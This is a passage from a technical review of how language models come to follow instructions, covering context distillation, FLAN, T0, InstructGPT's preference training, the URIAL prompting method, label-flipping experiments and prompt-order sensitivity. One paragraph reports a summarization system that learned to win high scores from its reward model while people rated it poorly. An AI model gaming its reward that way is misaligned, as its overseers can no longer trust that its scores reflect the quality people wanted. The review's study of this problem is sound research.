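A 4,600-word prompt also takes up room in the context window and adds computation to every answer. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt would avoid both problems, but it has a different effect. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next because it behaves as if it were partway through the list. Fine-tuning on the same list teaches the model that lists of numbers are common, but it won't make the model start its next text with 64.

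Askell and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it. They called this context distillation. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy in training, and X is text from a large collection, such as the original training data. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single next token x it is

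Σ p₀(x | C) × log [ p₀(x | C) / p_θ(x) ]

summed over all possible tokens. Suppose that after a user's question the prompted model gives a probability of 0.8 to a token that begins an answer and 0.2 to one that begins another question. If the copy starts with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.36. When it reaches 0.7 and 0.3, the loss has fallen to about 0.03, and it is zero when the two models agree.

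The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests, including those for toxicity. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so distillation may have slightly reduced the quality of the responses.

Context distillation is meant to produce one permanent weight change that works for every input, unlike the temporary, query-specific changes that Dherin and colleagues later described. It also shows that instruction following can be put into the weights without collecting new data about what people want, since the distilled copy learned only from the prompt and the original model.

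### Training on tasks phrased as instructions

Instruction tuning requires new data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used templates to rewrite more than 60 existing datasets as instructions, then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter language model on them. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task they had excluded from training.

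With no demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin on six of them. Two of the six, ANLI and RTE, test whether one statement follows from another, a kind of comparison GPT-3 had been weak at. FLAN had not been trained on the types of task used in the tests, so it must have learned something more general from the 60 training datasets than how to do each one. Varying the training showed that success depended on the number of datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions.

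*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports similar results for T0, a smaller model whose developers wrote several differently worded prompts for each dataset. T0 often outperformed much larger models, up to 16 times its size according to the review *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023). The variety of prompts also mattered here, presumably because a model trained on only one wording can learn to recognise it without learning to follow it.

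### Training on what people prefer

The datasets behind FLAN and T0 came from researchers, who favour tasks with answers that are easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI instead started from requests that customers typed into the company's online service, along with some that its contractors wrote. They used these requests to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts.
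2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, for 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which gives any response a score for how much people would like it.
3. The supervised model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the scores that the reward model gave them.

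For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, the loss of the reward model r is

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns a difference in score into the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

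The third step can go wrong if the model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Kenton and colleagues describe an earlier summarization system that ended up getting high scores from its reward model but poor ones from people. To prevent this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's probabilities moved away from those of the supervised model. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because without it InstructGPT got worse at translation and on several other benchmarks.

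### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues included a version of GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix designed to make it follow instructions, because GPT-3 was already known to need a good prompt and plain GPT-3 would have been too easy a comparison. Two of them competed to find the best prefix. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for their two best, and the winner was the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. Raters then compared outputs from the different models, all with 175 billion parameters.

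| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no prefix | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 after the first step only (the supervised model) | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | 79% (± 4) |

Ouyang and colleagues rank InstructGPT first, followed by the supervised model, prompted GPT-3 and plain GPT-3. The head-to-head figures don't clearly distinguish the prompted model from the supervised one, so the gap between them may be small.

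The prefix lowered the odds in InstructGPT's favour from almost 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. If preferences add up the way they do in the reward model, the prefix closed about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. That is a lot for an hour's work, and a longer search might have closed more, but training clearly added something that this prefix did not.

Most of the test prompts came from people who were using early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. InstructGPT also did well on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The researchers didn't try the prefix on these because the customers had designed them to work with GPT-3.

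The results for FLAN's and T0's data are evidence against the idea that any instruction tuning is enough. The two versions of GPT-3, each trained on about a million examples from one of these datasets, scored only about as well on a seven-point quality scale as GPT-3 with the prefix. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets contain mostly classification and question answering tasks.

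InstructGPT generalised beyond English, which made up more than 96% of its fine-tuning data, and wrote a story in French about a frog. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

A training set can leave out cases, just as a prompt can. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions, but it could still treat a nonsense question as a sensible one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe eating socks helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false premise.

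### Assistants without training

If a prefix written in an hour could close half the gap, a better prefix on a better base model might close all of it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that it sometimes does. They first examined what tuning changes by having a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 questions. For each token of an answer, they gave the base version of Llama-2 the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

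The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most disagreements involved words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and disagreements were more common near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

The test is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because by the middle of an answer the base model has half of a good answer in its context, which is a very strong prompt. Counting tokens also understates the importance of the early ones, since a reply that begins with "Sorry" will go on to be a refusal.

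The URIAL method supplies the style through a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. The prompt contains a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three questions with model answers. Each answer first engages with the question, then sets out its points in detail and ends with a friendly summary. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant instead offers sympathy and constructive advice. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the outputs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, safety and four other qualities.

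| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Ordinary examples with plain answers raised Llama-2 7B's score only to 3.18. Choosing examples similar to each new question, a method that *In-Context Alignment* (2023) had tried on the same family of models, raised it to 3.72. Most of the improvement therefore depended on how the answers were written.

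Lin and colleagues had modelled that style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had acquired it through training on human preferences, so URIAL copied the results of such training without repeating it. Its base models were also newer than GPT-3. Kenton and colleagues had predicted that the output of language models would end up in the training text of later ones, and a base model from 2023 may already have been trained on many answers by AI assistants, while GPT-3 had far fewer to learn from. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

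### How well URIAL holds up

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
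| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions on first answers only for the first two models in the table, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Its first-answer scores were almost the same on the two Llama models, while the tuned version improved by more than a point and a half between them. URIAL's early success against tuning seems to have depended partly on the quality of the tuning at the time.

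URIAL had a larger weakness on follow-up questions. Its three examples each contain a single question and answer, and adding more examples of this kind lowered the follow-up scores. When Zhao and colleagues gave each example a second turn, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of the tuned model's 7.73. Adding high-quality examples also improved first answers, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples.

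Some of URIAL's apparent gains came from its decoding settings rather than its prompt. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did well with almost any settings. Tuning had apparently moved probability away from bad continuations, so even random sampling rarely picked one.

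Zhao and colleagues also gave prompting and fine-tuning the same examples, which is a fairer test than comparing a short prompt with a company's entire tuning process. On Mistral, the two methods gave almost identical first answers with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting with 20 to 30. But fine-tuning gave better follow-up answers on both models, even though its examples also had only one turn. A prompted model tends to copy the format of its examples, including features that nobody meant to specify.

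Later results are similarly mixed. *RIDE* (2025) reports that restyled examples let the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1 beat its tuned version on three datasets, but URIAL had already done well on the same pair of models. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested URIAL on a model adapted to Basque. The base model's average score rose from 2.98 to 3.99 with URIAL, while the tuned version reached 4.57. URIAL nearly matched tuning on language quality and safety but fell furthest behind on the depth of the answers, which is hard to explain if tuning only teaches a style of answering.

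Base models still need training to follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a recent base model from the Ministral family treating an instruction as text to complete. It also notes that developers now often tune models on millions of examples, while InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstrations.

### What moved into the weights

In context distillation, the fixed prompt C specified the general conduct of an assistant, such as answering a question, staying polite and stopping at the end of a reply. Training moved this conduct into the weights, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish documents about the conduct they want. The user still has to supply the request, because developers cannot know in advance what each user will want, such as a story about a frog.

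Some of InstructGPT's training prompts stated the task as an instruction, while others used the older methods of giving a few examples or beginning a text for the model to continue. The contractors had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. Training therefore didn't replace few-shot prompting, though recent models often gain little from examples.

Tuning doesn't make a model give more weight to everything in its prompt. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested models with prompts stating beliefs that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Most base models went along with the stated belief at least as often as their tuned versions, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B did so considerably more often than its base model. A base model predicts how a text continues, and a false statement is good evidence about what the rest of the text will say. Tuning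 may weaken the effect of such statements while strengthening the effect of requests.

The toxicity of InstructGPT's output still depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training and left it to later work to make a model refuse.

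## Whether models use the answers in the examples or only their format

Researchers have tested whether models use the answers in the examples by changing those answers and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Wrong answers should mislead a model that learns the task from the way the examples pair inputs with answers. They should do little harm if the examples only help the model pick out a task it already knows, as long as the prompt still looks like that task.

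The table shows four versions of a prompt for sorting film reviews. A coin toss picks each label in the random version, and the flipped version swaps the two labels. The arbitrary version uses "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones. The last two rows give the expected answer to a new review, "A dull story, badly told".

| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
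|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm, funny and beautifully acted" | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| "Two hours I will never get back" | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| "The best thriller of the year" | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| "Flat jokes and a lazy script" | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| *Answer if the model learns the pairing* | negative | either | positive | foo |
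| *Answer if it only recognises the task* | negative | negative | negative | a guess |

The Bayesian version of task location falls between these extremes because it treats the labels as evidence, along with the reviews and the layout. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the labels being swapped, and each flipped example is nine times as likely if they are swapped as if they aren't. Four such examples bring the odds to about 6.6 to 1 in favour of a swap. So a model that follows flipped labels could still be locating a task, as long as "sentiment with the labels swapped" was among the tasks it could locate.

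### Random labels cost little on average

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to GPT-3. They used each model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. They tested on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt.

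Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. MetaICL, a copy of GPT-2 trained further on prompts made of demonstrations, lost the least, at under a point. Even when every label was wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification. GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

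These results fit task location very well, and Min and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell's version of it. But Min and colleagues consider demonstrations the clearest and easiest way to get a model to do a task, so they disagree with Reynolds and McDonell about whether demonstrations are necessary.

However, with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a third model did not do significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. Random labels could hardly lower their accuracy on those datasets, so the averages may understate how much correct labels matter. The team could afford to test GPT-3 on only six of the 26 datasets.

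### What the examples contributed instead

If the pairing of inputs and labels mattered so little, something else in the demonstrations must have raised the scores. Min and colleagues changed the other parts one at a time. One of their datasets contains financial news labeled "positive", "neutral" or "negative". A typical demonstration reports rising circulation revenue in Finland and Sweden and is labeled "positive".

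To test whether the inputs mattered, they replaced the financial sentences with random text from another source, such as a description of a lithograph in very good condition, and kept random labels from the right set. This lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method they tested. They suggest that familiar kinds of input make the task more like ordinary text prediction.

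They then restored the financial sentences and replaced the labels with random English words, so that the revenue report might be followed by "unanimity". Direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the right set. Channel models lost at most 2 points, presumably because they don't have to produce a label. Unlike the labels in the "foo" and "bar" prompt, these words followed no rule that a model could learn.

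Finally, they tested demonstrations that contained only inputs or only labels. In both cases, the models performed about as well as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. The paired format was useful even with poor contents. Direct MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification when random sentences were paired with random labels.

Demonstrations therefore show the model which answers are allowed, what the inputs look like and how to lay out a reply, and these account for most of the improvement in this study. Someone with unlabelled reviews could label them at random and still get most of the benefit of a few-shot prompt.

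### Large differences between tasks

An average over many datasets can hide large effects on a few. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested mainly GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. In their own set-up, the average slope was 0.309, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points.

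The figures below are accuracies from their full results. "Shuffled" means that they reassigned the prompt's labels among its inputs, so the mix of labels stayed the same.

| Dataset and model | No examples | Correct | Random | Shuffled | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| Film reviews, GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 70.7 |
| Question types, GPT-J | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
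| Entailment (RTE), GPT-J | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 44.6 |
| Hate speech, GPT-J | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 |

On film reviews, random labels cost GPT-J 37 points and GPT-NeoX only 3. To compare such cases, Yoo and colleagues divide the loss from random labels by the gain from correct demonstrations:

(correct − random) / (correct − no examples)

For GPT-NeoX this ratio is 3.3 / 13.7, or about 0.24, so roughly a quarter of the gain depended on the labels being right. For GPT-J the ratio is 2.5 before being capped at 1, because random labels left the model well below its score with no examples.

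Entailment has the opposite problem, because GPT-J was close to guessing in most conditions and random labels could hardly hurt it. Across the 17 datasets, the labels mattered least on the tasks the models did worst on. This supports the suspicion that some of the small losses in the earlier study came from models that were guessing. That study also left out the film-review and question-type datasets, where the effect was large.

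The hate-speech result is misleading, though its gap of 66.5 points between correct and wrong labels makes it look like the strongest evidence that labels matter. One class makes up most of the test set, and GPT-J's score without examples seems to come from giving almost every post that label. When the researchers shuffled the labels, GPT-J scored 87.7%, higher than with correct ones. It probably did worse in the other conditions because the frequency of each label changed, rather than because posts were paired with the wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues suspected this too. They balanced the labels on several uneven datasets and found smaller but still substantial effects.

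The measured effect of wrong labels also depended on the metric. Min and colleagues scored classification by macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, while Yoo and colleagues mainly used accuracy. On hate speech, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16.5 points but its macro-F1 by only 3.9. The channel method and a more detailed task description also reduced the effect of wrong labels.

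### Flipped labels and meaningless ones

Random labels are a weak test of learning because they contain no rule to learn. A stronger test is to flip the labels, which gives the model a clear rule that contradicts its training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families on flipped labels, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score near 0%, and one that ignored them would score as well as it did without flipping.

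Small models mostly kept their original answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually gave the swapped label. The original GPT-3 dropped only to about the level of guessing, so its usual associations stopped helping but it did not adopt the new ones.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". All models did worse, but the larger ones declined much less. On entailment, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it. A large model could work out what "foo" meant because it consistently replaced the same label, whereas the model in Min and colleagues' financial example had no way to learn what "unanimity" stood for.

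One test used numbers so that models could not rely on word meanings. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on which side of a hidden linear threshold it fell. The largest version of Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, beat guessing by 19 points, while smaller versions beat it by at most 9. The test resembles Garg and colleagues' experiments on linear functions, except that their models were trained on prompts made for the purpose and Codex was trained on text and code.

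Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that greater size lets models override their earlier associations. That is plausible, but text-davinci-002 differs from the original GPT-3 in its training and perhaps in its size, which OpenAI has not published. PaLM is better evidence because its three versions had the same training data. In the largest drops within the PaLM family, accuracy fell to 31%.

Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from the examples, by 9.6 points in the smallest version. But when the examples had flipped labels, the tuned models' accuracy against the correct labels never fell below guessing, as it would have if they had followed the examples. Instruction tuning had used ordinary labels with their usual meanings, which may have made "positive" and "negative" harder to redefine.

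### Confidence and private messages

A correct answer counts the same toward accuracy whether the model gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.95, so wrong labels in the prompt could make a model much less confident without changing its accuracy. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the average log probability that models gave to the correct label, at every prompt length from no examples to a full context window.

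Random labels lowered this measure in almost every case where a model had been doing better than guessing. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on film reviews, it fell by 0.51, meaning the typical probability of the right label dropped by about 40%. The effect grew with the number of examples, so Min and colleagues' prompts, which had only 16, would have understated it.

This shows that models use the pairings, but it doesn't show that they learn the task from them. A model that recognised sentiment classification and detected unreliable labels would also become less certain. Kossen and colleagues therefore built a task that no training text could have contained. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked models to identify the writer. Training may have taught a model about writing styles in general, but not which style belonged to which of these two people.

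All but one of the models tested did better than guessing, and Llama-2 improved with more examples and at larger sizes. This is the best evidence from text that a language model can learn a new pairing from its prompt. Rong's earlier experiment with GPT-3, which labelled sports as animals, also suggested this but used familiar categories.

The models' predictions also stayed biased toward what they had learned in training. With flipped labels, their accuracy on the new labels rose above chance, but their confidence stayed lower than with ordinary labels and levelled off before the context window was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as examples accumulated. When the labels were "A" and "B" instead, the models learned either assignment equally well, faster than flipped labels but more slowly than ordinary ones.

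Neither account easily explains that plateau. An ordinary learning algorithm should eventually follow the data it receives. An ideal Bayesian that initially gave swapped labels any nonzero probability should also become nearly certain of them after enough examples, as in the calculation with odds of 1,000 to 1.

In a further test, the rule changed halfway through the prompt, so that the prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples. Models favoured whichever rule came later, whereas a learner that treated all its data equally would have had no preference.

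### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes that demonstrations help in two separate ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in training, which can work without correct labels. In task learning, the model learns a pairing of inputs and labels that training did not provide.

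In the film review example, random labels leave a model with only task recognition, because the prompt still looks like sentiment classification but the labels don't reliably match the reviews. Arbitrary labels require task learning, because even a model that recognises sentiment must learn from the examples which class is "foo". With correct labels, both can contribute, so an ordinary few-shot score doesn't show how much each contributes.

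Across the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families, Pan and colleagues found that task recognition alone gave useful results but didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared in larger models and kept improving with more demonstrations. This would explain why the sixteen examples in the first study seemed to do little beyond identifying the task, while larger models with more examples could follow the labels "foo" and "bar".

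In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities while models were still training and found that the two competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did at in-context learning overall. Two small models, combined using weights that adapted to these abilities, outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

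### Eight examples with the same label

Demonstrations with random labels still include every possible answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) instead gave every demonstration the same label. In one task, the model reads a description of an animal, such as one that barks and fetches sticks, and has to choose "dog" or "cat". Liu labeled all eight demonstrations "cat" and then tested the model on descriptions of dogs.

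Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% right, and four of them got none. With balanced labels, the same models scored between 51% and 86%. For the weaker ones that is barely better than guessing, so the collapse is most convincing in Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%. When seven of the eight labels were "cat", it still got 42% right. (The exact gaps are uncertain, since Liu's two sets of results for this task differ by up to 19 points.)

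To see where the right answer disappeared, Liu used the logit lens, which converts a network's activations at each layer into a provisional prediction. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, and the last few layers replaced it with "cat". In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with all "cat" labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as with balanced labels. This suggests that the models recognised the animal, but a later process driven by the labels in the prompt overrode the result.

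Liu then labeled each example with one of five meaningless words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in its prompt as the complete list of permitted answers. Liu also concludes that this contradicts the Bayesian account, under which varied nonsense labels should carry no information.

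That conclusion is too strong. Eight nonsense answers are good evidence that the ninth will also be nonsense, and a Bayesian predictor would use that evidence. The low probability of "dog" is also less surprising than it looks. In a version with four animals, the models assigned the correct word a probability of at most 0.2% even when the prompt had no examples, because nothing told them to answer with a single animal's name.

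In the four-animal version, when "dog" never appeared among the labels but "cat", "bird" and "fish" did, Pythia-1B chose "dog" for only 1% of the dogs, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B chose it for 44% and 46%. The models clearly favour labels that appear in the prompt, but two of the three could still choose one that didn't.

The result with eight identical labels is weaker evidence against the teaching view than against simple task recognition. An ordinary classifier trained on eight examples all labelled "cat" would answer "cat" too, whereas a model that only recognised the task would have relied on what it had already learned about dogs. However, the tests are small, with 10 items per class in the main experiments, and they concern base models. The gap shrank to 18 points in a tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B with its normal chat format.

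### Differences of definition and of result

Some of these disagreements are about the word "learning". Under Min and colleagues' strict definition, a model has to capture the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt, while under their broad one it only has to adapt to the format, the inputs and the set of labels. They conclude that their models learned new tasks only in the broad sense. Kossen and colleagues require more than either definition, since their ideal learner uses the labels, follows any pairing given enough examples, and treats every example equally. Language models met only the first requirement, so Kossen and colleagues say that models learn pairings but deny that this is conventional learning.

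The word "override" is similarly ambiguous. Jerry Wei and colleagues say that large models can override what they learned in training, and Kossen and colleagues reject the claim. In the most striking case of overriding, text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels just as well, so the overriding was incomplete, which is close to what Kossen and colleagues found in other models.

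Other disagreements are real, because the experiment with private messages refutes any general claim that language models can't learn a new pairing from a prompt. Min and colleagues tested established benchmarks and warned that artificial tasks might depend more on correct labels, so the experiment limits how far their finding extends but doesn't contradict their measurements.

The evidence on small models conflicts more directly. Jerry Wei and colleagues report that small models don't change their predictions when the labels are flipped, and Pan and colleagues found no significant difference between random and correct labels in such models. But Kossen and colleagues found clear differences in models with 7 billion parameters. Their more sensitive measure explains only part of the disagreement, since GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost about 41 points of plain accuracy on film reviews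 when every label was wrong.

How much the effect grows with model size is also unsettled. Jerry Wei, Kossen and their colleagues found that larger models respond more strongly to the labels, but Yoo and colleagues found that the response stopped growing at around 6 billion parameters. The second finding is less secure, because Yoo and colleagues used only six datasets for that comparison and ran GPT-3 once.

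## How much wording, order and hidden tuning decide the result

A human reader would say that two prompts specify the same task if they contain the same examples in a different order or make the same request in different words. If a model does well with one and badly with the other, something besides the meaning of the prompt is affecting its performance. The experiments with random and flipped labels changed the content of the examples, but other researchers have changed only the order, layout or wording.

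### The same examples in a different order

*Calibrate Before Use* describes a prompt with only two examples. One is a film review that calls a Disney sequel "fairly lame", labelled "Negative", and the other recommends a quiet independent film, labelled "Positive". A version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly when the negative review came first, but 51.3%, about as good as guessing, when the positive review came first. The paper's swing from 54% to 93% with four examples also came from this smaller version, not the full GPT-3.

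Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 possible orders of four labelled film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Which orders worked well depended on the model. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The correlation between the orders' accuracy rankings on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and on the full model was 0.05, so a good order for one didn't predict a good order for the other. Adding more examples raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied a lot with order.

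The full GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews. Its accuracy averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But on Subj, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the full model averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. (These figures cover different sets of examples as well as different orders, and the cost of GPT-3 limited Lu and colleagues to two sets and 12 orders of each.)

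### Three biases and a way to correct them

When an order failed, the model usually gave most of its inputs the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* traces this to three biases:

- **Frequent answers:** The model favours labels that are common in the prompt. When the smaller GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, half of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter should have.
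- **Recent answers:** The model favours labels near the end of the prompt. With a prompt that was three-quarters positive but ended with a negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- **Common words:** The model favours words that were common in its training text. In sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

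The first bias may explain some cases where one example did worse than none, because the model often just repeated that example's label.

These are biases only relative to the task the user had in mind. They are fairly sensible as predictions about text, because the last few lines of a page often help predict the next one.

The team's correction, called contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and then divides it out. For each possible answer y to an input x,

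q(y) ∝ p(y | examples, x) / p(y | examples, "N/A")

Suppose a model is given "N/A" in place of a review and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative". "N/A" expresses no opinion, so this skew must come from the prompt and the model's own bias. For an actual review, the model gives 0.6 to "positive" and 0.4 to "negative", so without calibration the answer is "positive". Calibration divides each probability by its "N/A" value, giving 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, and rescales the results to add up to 1, giving 0.39 and 0.61. The answer is now "negative", because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6.

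This method needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, and it sometimes helped a lot. On a news classification task with four examples, the full GPT-3's average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. In other cases it had no effect or lowered accuracy slightly. The choice of empty input also mattered. In one test on film reviews, the word "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while a string of random letters raised it to 79.3%.

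The success of calibration suggests that many bad prompts harm the final choice of label more than the model's assessment of the input. With one sentiment prompt, for example, the model would have been right 94% of the time if it had answered "positive" only when the probability of "positive" was above 0.68, rather than above 0.5. But Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied a lot with the order of the examples after calibration, so a shift in the label probabilities can't explain all of the variation.

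### Instructions that describe a different task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested how much the meaning of an instruction matters. They used entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In one pair from the dataset, the first sentence is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the second is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq". They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds to combine with such pairs.

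| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well with the misleading and irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Only the null templates were clearly worse. The researchers fine-tuned the other models on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt, so those results are about training. Those models also generally did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructions, but some did worse with misleading ones.

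The GPT-3 result is less surprising given that the examples had already specified the task and the instruction added little information. A person who saw 16 solved pairs, each with a yes-or-no answer that fit entailment, might also decide that the question about sports was a mistake and follow the examples.

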